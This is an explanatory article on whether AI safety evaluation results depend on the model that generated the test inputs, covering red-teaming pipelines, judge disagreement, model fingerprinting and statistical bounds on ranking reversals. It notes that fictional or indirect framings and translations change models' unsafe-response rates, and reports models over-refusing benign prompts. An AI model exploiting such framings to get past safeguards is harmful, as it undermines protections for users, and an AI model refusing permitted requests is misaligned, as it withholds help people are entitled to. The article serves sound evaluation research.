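# Do Safety Evaluations Generalize Across the Model That Generated the Test Inputs?

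## What does it mean for a safety test to depend on the model that wrote its inputs?

A safety evaluation tests how often, and in what ways, an AI system behaves harmfully. The tester sends the system a set of inputs, such as requests for help with fraud or messages from someone in distress, and counts the unsafe responses. In the early years people wrote most of these inputs by hand, but AI models now write a large share of them. The measured failure rate can therefore depend on the model that wrote the inputs as well as on the system being tested. For example, a system might fail on 5% of the inputs from one model and 20% of the inputs from another.

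### The parts of a machine-written test

The target is the model or filter under test. The generator is the model that turns seeds, such as a topic, a harmful goal or a written policy, into test inputs. The target responds to each input, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether the response is unsafe. The failure rate is the share of inputs that produce an unsafe response. Papers on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) call this the attack success rate.

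*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) gives about the simplest example of a safety test with AI-written inputs. The test started from ten short policies, such as a ban on false factual claims. A platform from the company Aymara AI wrote 25 prompts for each policy, twenty commercial language models answered all 250, and an AI rater marked every answer pass or fail. The models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%.

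To test for risks that only appear in conversation, testers use an auditor, a generator that talks with the target over several turns and adapts to its replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a test. Policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. Whether the target behaved appropriately throughout is judged against a rubric for the risk area. Because the auditor's messages depend on the target's replies, no two targets receive quite the same inputs.

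One model can have several roles in a safety test. In the safety suite of *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, GLM-5.2 wrote the machine-generated prompts, graded the answers and was one of the models tested.

### Why developers use generated inputs

One reason to have models write test inputs is the burden of writing them by hand. In *NodeSyn*, a Google project, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe that work as slow, hard to scale and limited by the writers' outlook. They add that it requires people to imagine traumatic scenarios repeatedly. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) dates machine-written test inputs to 2022 work by Perez and colleagues, who used language models to test well beyond what manual red-teaming had covered.

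The other pressure is saturation. Once nearly every model passes a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports average scores of at least 99% on the safety tests in one widely used fixed collection and 97.5% on those in another. Fixed public prompts may also end up in the training data of later models. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says its single-turn tests, which used 6,000 handwritten prompts, are saturated. It added an experimental set of 140,000 synthetic prompts, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign requests for each of 14 policy areas.

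A modern pipeline can involve many steps and more than one model. The pipeline for *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) is seeded with 335 risk categories, drawn largely from laws and policies. For each category, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini writes eight candidate prompts, each with a random persona attached to vary the phrasing. A larger model, GPT-5.4, criticises every prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini rewrites it once or twice. A person can then choose the best five; otherwise, the pipeline keeps the first five. GPT-5.4-mini next applies a known attack technique to them, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-plus translates everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. In the evaluation, 14 target models each received 2,680 prompts, and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the responses.

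In *AIR-BENCH Live*, where a score of 1 means refusing everything, all but two models scored between 0.17 (Mistral Large) and 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5). The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 because moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the models, so their scores measured the filters.

### The failure rate and the generator effect

For a target M and a generator G, let R(M, G) be the chance that M fails on an input drawn from G:

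R(M, G) = Pr[M responds unsafely to x], where x is a random input from G.

The tester estimates R by drawing n inputs, counting k failures and reporting k/n. If the true rate is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 250 inputs and about 16 with the 25 inputs that Contreras used per policy. When the generator is an auditor, x stands for a whole conversation.

This way of writing the rate follows *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which argues that an attack success rate estimates a probability, and that this probability has no definite value until someone fixes a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful goals and the conditions of the attack. Those conditions include which model wrote the prompts. Models leave recognisable regularities, or fingerprints, in what they write, so two models given the same seed do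 not produce the same inputs.

The generator effect is the change in a target's result when only the generator changes. For a switch from generator A to generator B, it is R(M, B) − R(M, A). This effect is hard to isolate because a new generator usually comes with other changes that can also affect the failure rate.

The measured attack success rate can change with the judge, even when the inputs and responses stay the same. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges over the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The measured rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One classifier gave Llama-2 a higher rate than Llama-3 (4.4% and 1.9%), though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's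 moderation tool gave Llama-2 the lower rate (3.5% and 7.7%). One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found similar rates for the two models (4.2% and 5.0%).

Using one judge throughout helps, but that judge may still make more mistakes on some material than on other material. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if a judge catches a share t of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the measured rate of unsafe responses will on average be tR + f(1 − R), where R is the true rate. Two systems that both fail half the time can then score 60% and 46%, even if the judge is 80% accurate on each. The same could happen between generators. If one generator writes prompts that draw rambling answers, and the judge wrongly flags some of those answers as unsafe, the measured rate rises although the target behaves no worse. The size of this effect varies in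 practice. When Deniz and colleagues regraded their safety benchmark with a second judge, no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

Seeds also affect failure rates, separately from the model that writes the questions. The *NodeSyn* pipeline builds a tree of topics before it writes any questions. Rashid and colleagues ran it with two levels of topics, then again with a third, more detailed level. Adding the third level raised the average failure rate of four target models from 24.86% to 29.78% on medical advice and from 13.76% to 16.47% on self-harm.

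Instructions about style also affect the results, as Anthropic's two sets of prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate. On harmful requests, four Claude models ranked in the same order on the synthetic prompts as on the handwritten ones. On benign requests, where refusing is the failure, the order nearly reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of the handwritten prompts, the fewest of the four, and 8.50% of the synthetic ones, the most. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.68% to 0.04%. Anthropic attributes the difference between the models mainly to its staff's deliberate choice to have harmless questions wrapped in elaborate justifications, which Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat as suspicious. The synthetic set was also in English only and lacked one policy area, so it is unclear whether the switch from human to machine authorship explains any of the reversal.

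The choice of attack method can matter more than everything else. On the same 520 harmful requests, Wan and colleagues found gaps of 58 to 91 percentage points between two methods, whichever judge they used. The number of attempts counts as part of the method. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

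Published comparisons often change several of these things together. In *NodeSyn*, the target labelled Model B failed on 31.80% of the human-written medical questions, the worst result of the four targets, and on 5.10% of a generic machine-written set, tied for the best. The two sets differed in topics and purpose as well as in authorship. *AIR-BENCH Live* similarly compares its new English prompts with those of its 2024 predecessor, using the same judge for both. Safety scores were 0.06 lower on average on the new prompts, and Kimi K2 dropped from fourth to ninth among the 14 targets. But the new set also had 21 extra risk categories and a different way of varying its prompts, so Naphade and colleagues measured the effect of a whole new pipeline.

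To isolate the generator's effect, an experimenter has to give at least two generators the same seeds and instructions and hold the attack method and the judge fixed, ideally in a crossed design that runs every generator against every target. Each generator also needs repeat runs, because results can change between batches of inputs from the same generator. Deniz and colleagues ran their safety pipeline three times and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was about 0.93, so a tau of 0.85 between two generators would have to be compared with a figure like that rather than with 1.

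### Agreement in level, in ranking and in findings

Whether a generator effect is a problem depends on the decision the test supports. A developer who will release a model only if its failure rate stays below some limit needs agreement in level, where two generators give a target about the same failure rate. A customer choosing between models needs only agreement in ranking, where the generators put the targets in the same order of safety, even if one generator is much harsher. Engineers who want to repair a model need agreement in findings, where the generators reveal the same kinds of failure.

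The figures below are invented. They give the failure rates of three targets on inputs from three generators.

| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Target 2 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Target 3 | 30% | 55% | 25% |

The targets rank in the same order on A's and B's inputs (tau = 1), but their failure rates are very different on the two sets. The failure rates on C's inputs differ from both, and C's ranking has a tau of −1/3 with each of the others because two of the three pairs of targets swap order. If the developer's limit is a failure rate of 20%, Targets 1 and 2 pass on A's inputs, none pass on B's, and only Target 2 passes on C's. A customer looking for the safest model would choose Target 1 based on the results from A's or B's inputs, but Target 1 is the worst of the three on C's.

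The averages alone would not show this. They are 20% for A, 40% for B and 25% for C, so C looks like the closer match to A.

If changing the generator shifts every target's failure rate by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Two targets change places only if the effect differs between them by more than the original gap. With generator A, Target 1's failure rate is 10 points lower than Target 2's. Switching to generator C adds 20 points to Target 1's rate and nothing to Target 2's, so Target 1 now ranks as less safe. On saturated tests, the gaps are so small that almost any uneven effect can reverse the ranking. On Anthropic's handwritten harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses 99.69% and 99.64% of the time. Generators that produced rates within a tenth of a point of each other could still put these two models in opposite orders.

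A table of failure rates does not show agreement in findings. Target 2 fails on 20% of A's inputs and 20% of C's, but the failures on A's inputs might all concern medical advice and those on C's might all concern fraud. A team that saw only A's results would fix the medical advice failures and release the model without fixing the fraud failures.

The exact refusal rate may hardly matter when the goal is to fix a model. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find examples of bad behaviour rather than compare percentages. By that standard Anthropic's synthetic benign prompts were useful, however much of the change in refusal rate was due to who wrote them. The handwritten prompts had a refusal rate of 0.09%, which gave engineers almost no refusals to examine, while the synthetic prompts revealed that Sonnet 4.5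 tended to treat long explanations from users as suspicious.

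## How different are the texts that different models write?

A generator effect can arise only if two generators write different inputs. Researchers usually measure the difference between models' texts by training a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. If two models wrote in exactly the same way, even the best classifier could only guess, so accuracy above chance shows that their texts differ. The difference may still be trivial: a model that always put spaces around its dashes would be easy to recognise, but a target might respond to its inputs just as it does to any other model's. To work out how far a failure rate could move, researchers must also convert the accuracy into a distance between the two sets of texts.

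### Naming the model behind a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all five. The team took the prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of instructions and dialogues, and collected 11,000 responses from each model. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model to identify which model wrote each one, then tested it on the remaining 1,000. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In tests with only two models, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%, depending on the pair.

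Four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) were almost as easy to tell apart, with 96.3% accuracy. Sun and colleagues used these four to check whether the classifier had learned something specific to UltraChat. They trained it on responses to one of four prompt collections and tested it on the other three, and accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%. Asking the models for short answers or plain text lowered accuracy only to 93.0% and 91.4%, respectively. Changing how a single model samples its words made almost no detectable difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier could tell two sampling methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, therefore changes the text much less than switching models does.

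Texts by models released in 2026 are still recognisable, and recognising them no longer requires a specially trained classifier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They showed each text to another model and asked who wrote it, without offering a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight companies. It was poor at naming the exact version, getting only one right among the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

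The classifier's accuracy also drops when both the subject area and the model version differ from those in training. In this setting, the best method in *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) identified the source of 74.27% of texts.

### Words, formatting and meaning

To find out which features of the text the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. These are the results for the five chat models.

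| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all words masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice is the strongest clue to which model wrote a text. Shuffling the words of a response removes its grammar and argument, but its author can still be identified nearly nine times out of ten. Some of the differences are in stock phrases. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The models also differed in their use of the most common words, with Claude using "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the others.

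Headings, lists and bold type alone are enough to identify the model with 73.1% accuracy. Removing them and the punctuation from the full text lowers accuracy by only two points, because the words already give the same information. This overlap means the figures in the table are not shares of the fingerprint that add up to 100%.

It is harder to measure how much of the difference comes from meaning. Sun and colleagues interpret the results for paraphrases and translations as evidence that much of it does. That conclusion is probably too strong, since a paraphrase also keeps the order of the points, the amount of detail and much of the sentence structure. The summaries are a better test because they discard most of that, and accuracy on them was 58.1%, still almost three times chance. So the models' responses did differ in content, though less clearly than in how they were written.

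Retraining the classifier on each altered version shows whether any identifying information is left, but not whether an existing classifier will still work. In *FDLLM*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the second question with a classifier for 20 models, built from 90,000 English and Chinese texts. Having another model polish the texts cut the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of misses and false attributions, by 27.3%. Translation cut it by 54.5%. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the information mostly survived translation, but a classifier has to be trained to find it. The same may be true of a target that has adapted to one generator's style.

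*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) repeated this kind of analysis with simpler classifiers, 799 prompts and eight newer models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The classifiers correctly identified which model wrote 80.1% of the responses from word and character patterns alone, 52.4% from layout, length and punctuation alone, and 81.4% from all the features together, compared with 12.5% by chance. Using all the features, they still identified 55.9% after a model had paraphrased each response and the researchers had removed its opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation.

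They also found that the fingerprint depends heavily on how much freedom the task allows. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts correctly identified which model wrote 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice and 87.8% of creative texts, but only 35.9% of rewritten passages and 39.4% of texts that combined given sources. Part of that drop may have occurred because the classifier saw few such tasks in training. But a model rewriting a given passage also has fewer choices to make, so less of its own style shows. By the same reasoning, two generators should write more similar test inputs from a detailed seed than from a topic alone.

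### Where the differences come from

The obvious explanation for why models write differently is that companies train them on different data. To test how much this explains, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models from scratch in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* and removed the differences between them one at a time.

The first experiment used six public models of about 7 billion parameters, none of them yet trained to follow instructions. Each model continued web pages from their opening characters. A classifier trained on a million texts per model identified which model had written a text 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Some of the fragments that best distinguished the models were left over from the preparation of training data, such as the label "Tags" at the end of a web page or the rows of X's that mask a phone number.

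Next, the team trained three models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy fell to 55.6%, even though guessing among three models is easier and would be right 33.3% of the time. Training on the same data removed most of the differences that identify which model wrote a text.

The remaining differences did not depend on size alone. Three models of 1 billion parameters with the same data and design could still be told apart 49.4% of the time if they had different learning rates, which set how far each training step adjusts the model. This fell to 46.1% if they differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which it meets the data, and to 39.9% if they differed only in starting weights. These last differences are slight, and when Suzuki and colleagues extended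 training to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in data order or only in starting weights became steadily harder to tell apart.

These were small models that continued web pages, whereas generators of test inputs are usually chat models with much further training. That training also strongly affects how a model writes. Sun and colleagues could tell Qwen2.5 7B from its own instruction-trained version 96.8% of the time. They also fine-tuned two unrelated base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. Accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they instead fine-tuned two copies of one base model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, the differences that identified each model's text depended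 more on the fine-tuning data than on the base model.

### Do models of one family write alike?

If data are the main source of the differences, models that share training data should write similarly. In an early test, *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg et al., 2024) counted how often each part of speech occurred in texts by models that are now long out of date. The frequencies were nearly the same for Meta's LLaMA models of every size. But they differed markedly among the models of BigScience, an open research project, so models from the same developer did not always write alike.

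The same team trained classifiers to separate machine-written from human text. The classifiers caught as large a share of machine-written text on new subjects as on familiar ones, but a much smaller share when the text came from a new generator.

Models with similar part-of-speech counts can still differ in other ways. Classifiers can tell models from the same family apart, though much less reliably than models from different families. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a response 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Modarres and colleagues tested six pairs of Llama models and could tell the two models in a pair apart with 61% to 72% accuracy, against 50% by chance.

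Models from different companies can also write alike, because some developers train their models on the output of a competitor's, a practice known as distillation. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The detectors cited specific habits of Claude's, such as its dry wit, and found them far less often in earlier models from the same two companies. This makes it less likely that they simply fell back on a familiar name because they did not recognize the new models, which Desai and colleagues think happened with most other open models that the detectors mistook for Claude. Anthropic has publicly accused both companies of distilling Claude.

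A distilled model's text can still differ from its teacher's. Modarres and colleagues examined three models distilled from larger ones and could tell student from teacher 75%, 78% and nearly 100% of the time. Knowing whether two generators share a family or come from different companies is therefore not enough to determine how similar they are. A tester who replaces Claude with Kimi K3 to check for a generator effect may be making a smaller change than expected, so a small effect would be weak evidence that the test generalizes to other generators.

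### From ordinary answers to test inputs

All of these experiments used answers, stories, articles or web text, and there are reasons to expect weaker fingerprints in the inputs of a safety test. Test prompts are often short. One safety benchmark, for example, specified prompts of 5 to 25 words. With only 50 words of paraphrased and cleaned text, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right just 22% to 27% of the time. Test prompts also imitate users, so the habits of a helpful assistant mostly don't fit. In the five-model experiment, the first token of a response was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy, but openings like "Certainly!" do not belong in a request for help with fraud. Many pipelines also filter or rewrite their prompts before use.

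No published study appears to have trained a classifier to identify which model generated adversarial prompts, test scenarios or simulated users. *Bloom*, a tool for automated audits, includes a comparison of the scenarios that different models write, but this is different from identifying which model wrote them. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes classifiers that distinguish real users from simulated ones in conversations with AI agents, using 19 features such as message length, politeness and how early the user volunteers information. Three models simulated the users, but the classifiers did not have to tell those models apart. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies individual models, but from what they do while browsing a website, not from what they write.

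The closest evidence from a safety test is indirect. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the benchmark with the short prompts, compares moderation filters. An uncensored version of a Mistral model wrote 380 of its 1,100 harmful prompts. In the first run, a small Mistral model used as a filter caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and beat the other filters by a wide margin. The team suspected that it was recognising text written by a related model. They used another model, trained to remove the Mistral style, to rewrite the 380 prompts. The filter's detection rate fell to about 94%, and no other filter's score changed materially.

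A fall of three points over 1,100 prompts is about 33 more misses. That is roughly 9% of the rewritten prompts, a fairly large effect on the part of the test that changed. Only the Mistral filter got worse, so it is unlikely that the rewriting just made the prompts harder to recognise as harmful. But this was one filter in one early run, and nobody trained a separate classifier to check that the prompts had a Mistral fingerprint before the rewrite or had lost it afterwards.

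### Style and content

For a safety test, it matters whether a classifier has detected a difference in style or in content. Two generators differ in style if they make the same request with different wording, punctuation, length or tone. They differ in content if they ask for different things. One may choose other topics, frame the request differently (for example, as a novelist's research or a worried parent's question) or ask for something more dangerous.

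Desai and colleagues similarly distinguish a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. Some of their documents were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a machine's in 98% of these stories, while other leading models did so in between 30% and 80%. This shows that a model's choice of content can still be recognisable after all its words are replaced, although the result concerns telling machines from people, not one machine from another.

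The company profiles in the same study include differences in both style and content. GPT's omission of the comma before the final "and" in a list is purely stylistic. Other habits are closer to content. GPT tends to stay generic and flag gaps in the evidence, Gemini tends to invent named sources and quotations, and Claude tends to treat opposing views charitably. Nobody has tested whether the models keep these habits when they write test inputs. If they do, GPT might write vaguer scenarios than Gemini from the same seed, and Claude might invent more sympathetic users.

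Differences in content seem more likely than differences in wording to change a failure rate. A target may well treat two wordings of one request alike, but there is no reason to expect it to be equally safe on two different requests. The more detailed topics in *NodeSyn* and the long justifications in Anthropic's synthetic prompts both changed the results. The designers made these changes on purpose, but a generator that tends to add detail or long justifications could make them without being told to.

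Style can matter too, especially if the target has learned to react to surface features. The Mistral filter is the most likely example so far. Differences in style and content also need different remedies. Having a third model rewrite every input removes some of each generator's style but mostly preserves its choice of topics, framing and severity. Tighter seeds limit the differences in content, but each generator still writes in its own words. A tester can't choose between these remedies based on a source classifier's high accuracy, because most of that accuracy can come from word choice alone.

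## When does a difference between generators change the measured failure rate?

A target can fail at the same rate on inputs from two generators even when those inputs are very different. The rate changes only if the target fails more often on the kinds of input that one generator produces more often than the other.

Statisticians call a change of generator a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for any given input does not. The target receives only the prompt's text, so its chance of responding unsafely to that text is the same whichever model wrote it. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the covariate shift assumption to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that treat different populations,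 although the same symptoms indicate the same diseases in each.

This holds only if the tester keeps the judge and the target's version and settings the same. Even then, the judge's errors can change the measured rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy differs significantly from one harmful behaviour to another. With auditors, the target also shapes the inputs, so two auditors may have similar conversations with one target and very different ones with another.

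### The total variation bound

Let r(x) be the chance that target M fails on input x, and let A(x) be the chance that generator A writes x. The failure rate is the average of r(x) over A's inputs:

R(M, A) = Σ A(x) r(x), summed over all possible inputs.

The effect of switching from generator A to generator B is therefore

R(M, B) − R(M, A) = Σ [B(x) − A(x)] r(x).

Since r(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the target always fails on the inputs that B is more likely to write than A, and never fails on any others. It then equals the total variation distance (TV) between A and B, which is the largest difference in probability that the two generators give to any one set of inputs. TV is 0 if A and B write every input equally often, and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The same reasoning applies with A and B swapped, so

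|R(M, B) − R(M, A)| ≤ TV(A, B).

If TV were 0.03, for example, a target that failed on 10% of A's inputs would fail on between 7% and 13% of B's.

TV also determines how well a classifier can tell the two generators apart. Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of texts from A and B. Its best strategy is to name whichever generator was more likely to write each text. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show that this strategy is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. A real classifier can do no better than that, which means its accuracy sets a minimum for TV:

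TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1.

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, every pair of chat models could be told apart with at least 97.2% accuracy, so TV was at least 0.94. If two generators' test inputs differed that much, the bound would barely limit the failure rate, because a target that failed on 5% of A's inputs could fail on 99% of B's without violating it.

A classifier's low accuracy can't prove that two generators are interchangeable. A classifier that is right 55% of the time shows that TV is at least 0.10, but a better one might be right 90% of the time on the same texts. When Sun and colleagues classified texts from four base models, accuracy was 66.0% with BERT, an older language model, and 87.3% with a newer one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of TV without assumptions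 about the distributions.

The formula applies only to two-way tests. If two of four generators write identically and the other two are always recognisable, the best four-way classifier is always right about the recognisable pair and right half the time about the identical pair, so its overall accuracy is 75%. The formula would then give a TV of 0.5, but TV is actually 0 between the identical generators and 1 between any other two. Similarly, Sun and colleagues reached 59.8% accuracy on four sizes of Qwen2.5, which the formula would turn into a TV of 0.20. But their two-way accuracies for the same models ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, which puts TV at 0.26 or more for the most similar pair and 0.71 or more for the least similar.

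The classifier must also classify one input at a time, because the failure rate is an average over single inputs. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance (TV) between batches of texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. A good classifier given a whole test set could therefore identify almost any generator, even one whose individual prompts were hard to recognise.

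### Recognisable generators with equal failure rates

Suppose generators A and B write the same requests, except that A starts each one with "Hi" and B with "Hello". A classifier can always tell which generator wrote a request, so TV is 1 and the bound allows any difference in failure rate. But if the greeting doesn't affect the target's responses, the target fails at the same rate on both sets of requests.

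The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible target, one that fails on exactly the inputs that reveal which generator wrote them. Few targets are likely to come close to this. The Mistral filter in *BELLS-O* may have been a mild case, since it seems to have done better on text in the style of a related model.

A tighter limit applies if the target's failure rate lies between a known minimum and maximum on every input. The generator effect is then at most TV × (maximum − minimum). For example, if a target's failure rate is between 10% and 15% on every input, switching generators can change the measured rate by at most five percentage points, however different the generators are.

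A distance that ignores irrelevant differences can also give a tighter limit. Ben-David and colleagues developed one for domain adaptation, the study of how a classifier trained on one source of data performs on another. They object that TV covers every possible set of inputs, including sets on which the classifiers in question could never go wrong. Their H-divergence covers only the sets that classifiers in a chosen class, H, can pick out. If H is simple enough, they can estimate the divergence from unlabelled samples by training a classifier from H to tell the two sources apart.

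A tester could apply the idea by listing the kinds of input on which the target might fail, such as fictional framings or long justifications, and comparing how often each generator writes them. If the target fails on only one kind on the list, and always fails on that kind, the generator effect can't exceed the largest difference between the generators in any listed kind's share of inputs. The two generators that differ only in their greetings would be at distance zero, because greetings would not be on the list.

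This works only if the list is right. A large language model can in principle respond to any feature that a source classifier can detect, so a list of everything it might respond to would bring the distance back up towards TV. Shortening the list requires evidence about what the target responds to, and that evidence comes mostly from testing the target.

Ben-David and colleagues' main theorem applies more directly to a moderation filter. It states that the filter's error on a new source is at most the sum of its error on the old source, half a divergence of this type, an allowance for sampling error, and λ. Here λ is the lowest combined error that any single filter in the class can achieve on the two sources. If no filter of that design could classify both A's and B's prompts well, λ is large, and a good result on A's prompts guarantees little about B's. The tester can't calculate λ without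 correct labels for B's prompts. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that even a divergence of zero may therefore not be enough to guarantee a good result on the new source.

Experiments on real prompts also suggest that the distance between two sets of prompts is a poor guide to the size of its effect. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned small models on prompts from one period or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model's answers with those of a model whose training included prompts from the tested period or group. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the user groups were closer to each other (0.61) than the time periods were (0.54). Yet models trained on the wrong user group lost about 87% of the comparisons, while those trained on the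 wrong period lost 44%. Part of that gap is probably due to the study's design, because in the comparisons over time the comparison model had also trained on the earlier months. Within those comparisons, losses did rise with distance. The study measured answer quality, not safety.

### How a different mix of inputs can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, two generators write only direct requests and fictional framings, in which the user asks for the same thing as part of a story. Generator A writes 80% direct requests and 20% fictional framings, while generator B writes 30% and 70%. The table gives two targets' failure rates.

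| | Direct requests | Fictional framings | All of A's inputs | All of B's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Target 2 | 12% | 15% | 12.6% | 14.1% |

Target 1 fails on 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of A's inputs and 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5% of B's. It is safer than the other target on A's inputs but less safe on B's, although neither target has changed.

With only two kinds of input, the generator effect is the change in the share of fictional framings multiplied by the gap between the target's failure rates on the two kinds. B's share is 50 points higher than A's. Target 1's gap is 25 points, so its failure rate rises by 12.5 points. Target 2's gap is 3 points, so its rate rises by 1.5. The two targets would tie if about 32% of the inputs were fictional framings. Target 1 would rank as safer below that share, and Target 2 would rank as safer above it.

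If one target is safer than another on every kind of input, it will have the lower failure rate whatever mix of inputs the generator produces. If each target is safer on some kind of input, some mix will reverse their order, but real generators may never produce one close to it.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much failure rates vary with the form of a request. The study put each of 370 harmful requests into five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five older models answered all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses. These are the failure rates for two of the forms.

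| Target | Original | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 was the least safe of the five models on the original requests and the second safest on the indirect ones. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.2, though several of the gaps on indirect questions are too small to be reliable. Only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept the original intent. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote these questions, which may have helped it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate halved as well, so authorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

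At these failure rates, reversing the ranking can require a large change in the mix. If a generator wrote only these two forms, DeepSeek-V3 would appear safer than GPT-4o mini only if more than about 88% of the inputs were indirect. Inputs from two generators that wrote 20% and 50% indirect questions would therefore produce the same ranking.

Most of the form changes had smaller effects. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original form were statistically significant, and most of those were decreases. But forms with similar failure rates often produced failures on different requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on no more than 14.9% of the requests in any one form, but it failed on 27.8% of them in at least one form. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to two of the other models five times each, no request that first got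 a safe response later got an unsafe one. Two generators that tend to use different forms could therefore produce similar failure rates while exposing failures on different requests.

Changing the mix of prompts can also reorder models on tests of ability. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) gave some prompts more weight than others in four standard benchmarks of reasoning and summarisation. Although they added no new prompts, scores changed by up to 10% and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14. These were the largest changes across several weighting schemes, so they indicate how large the effect can be more than its typical size.

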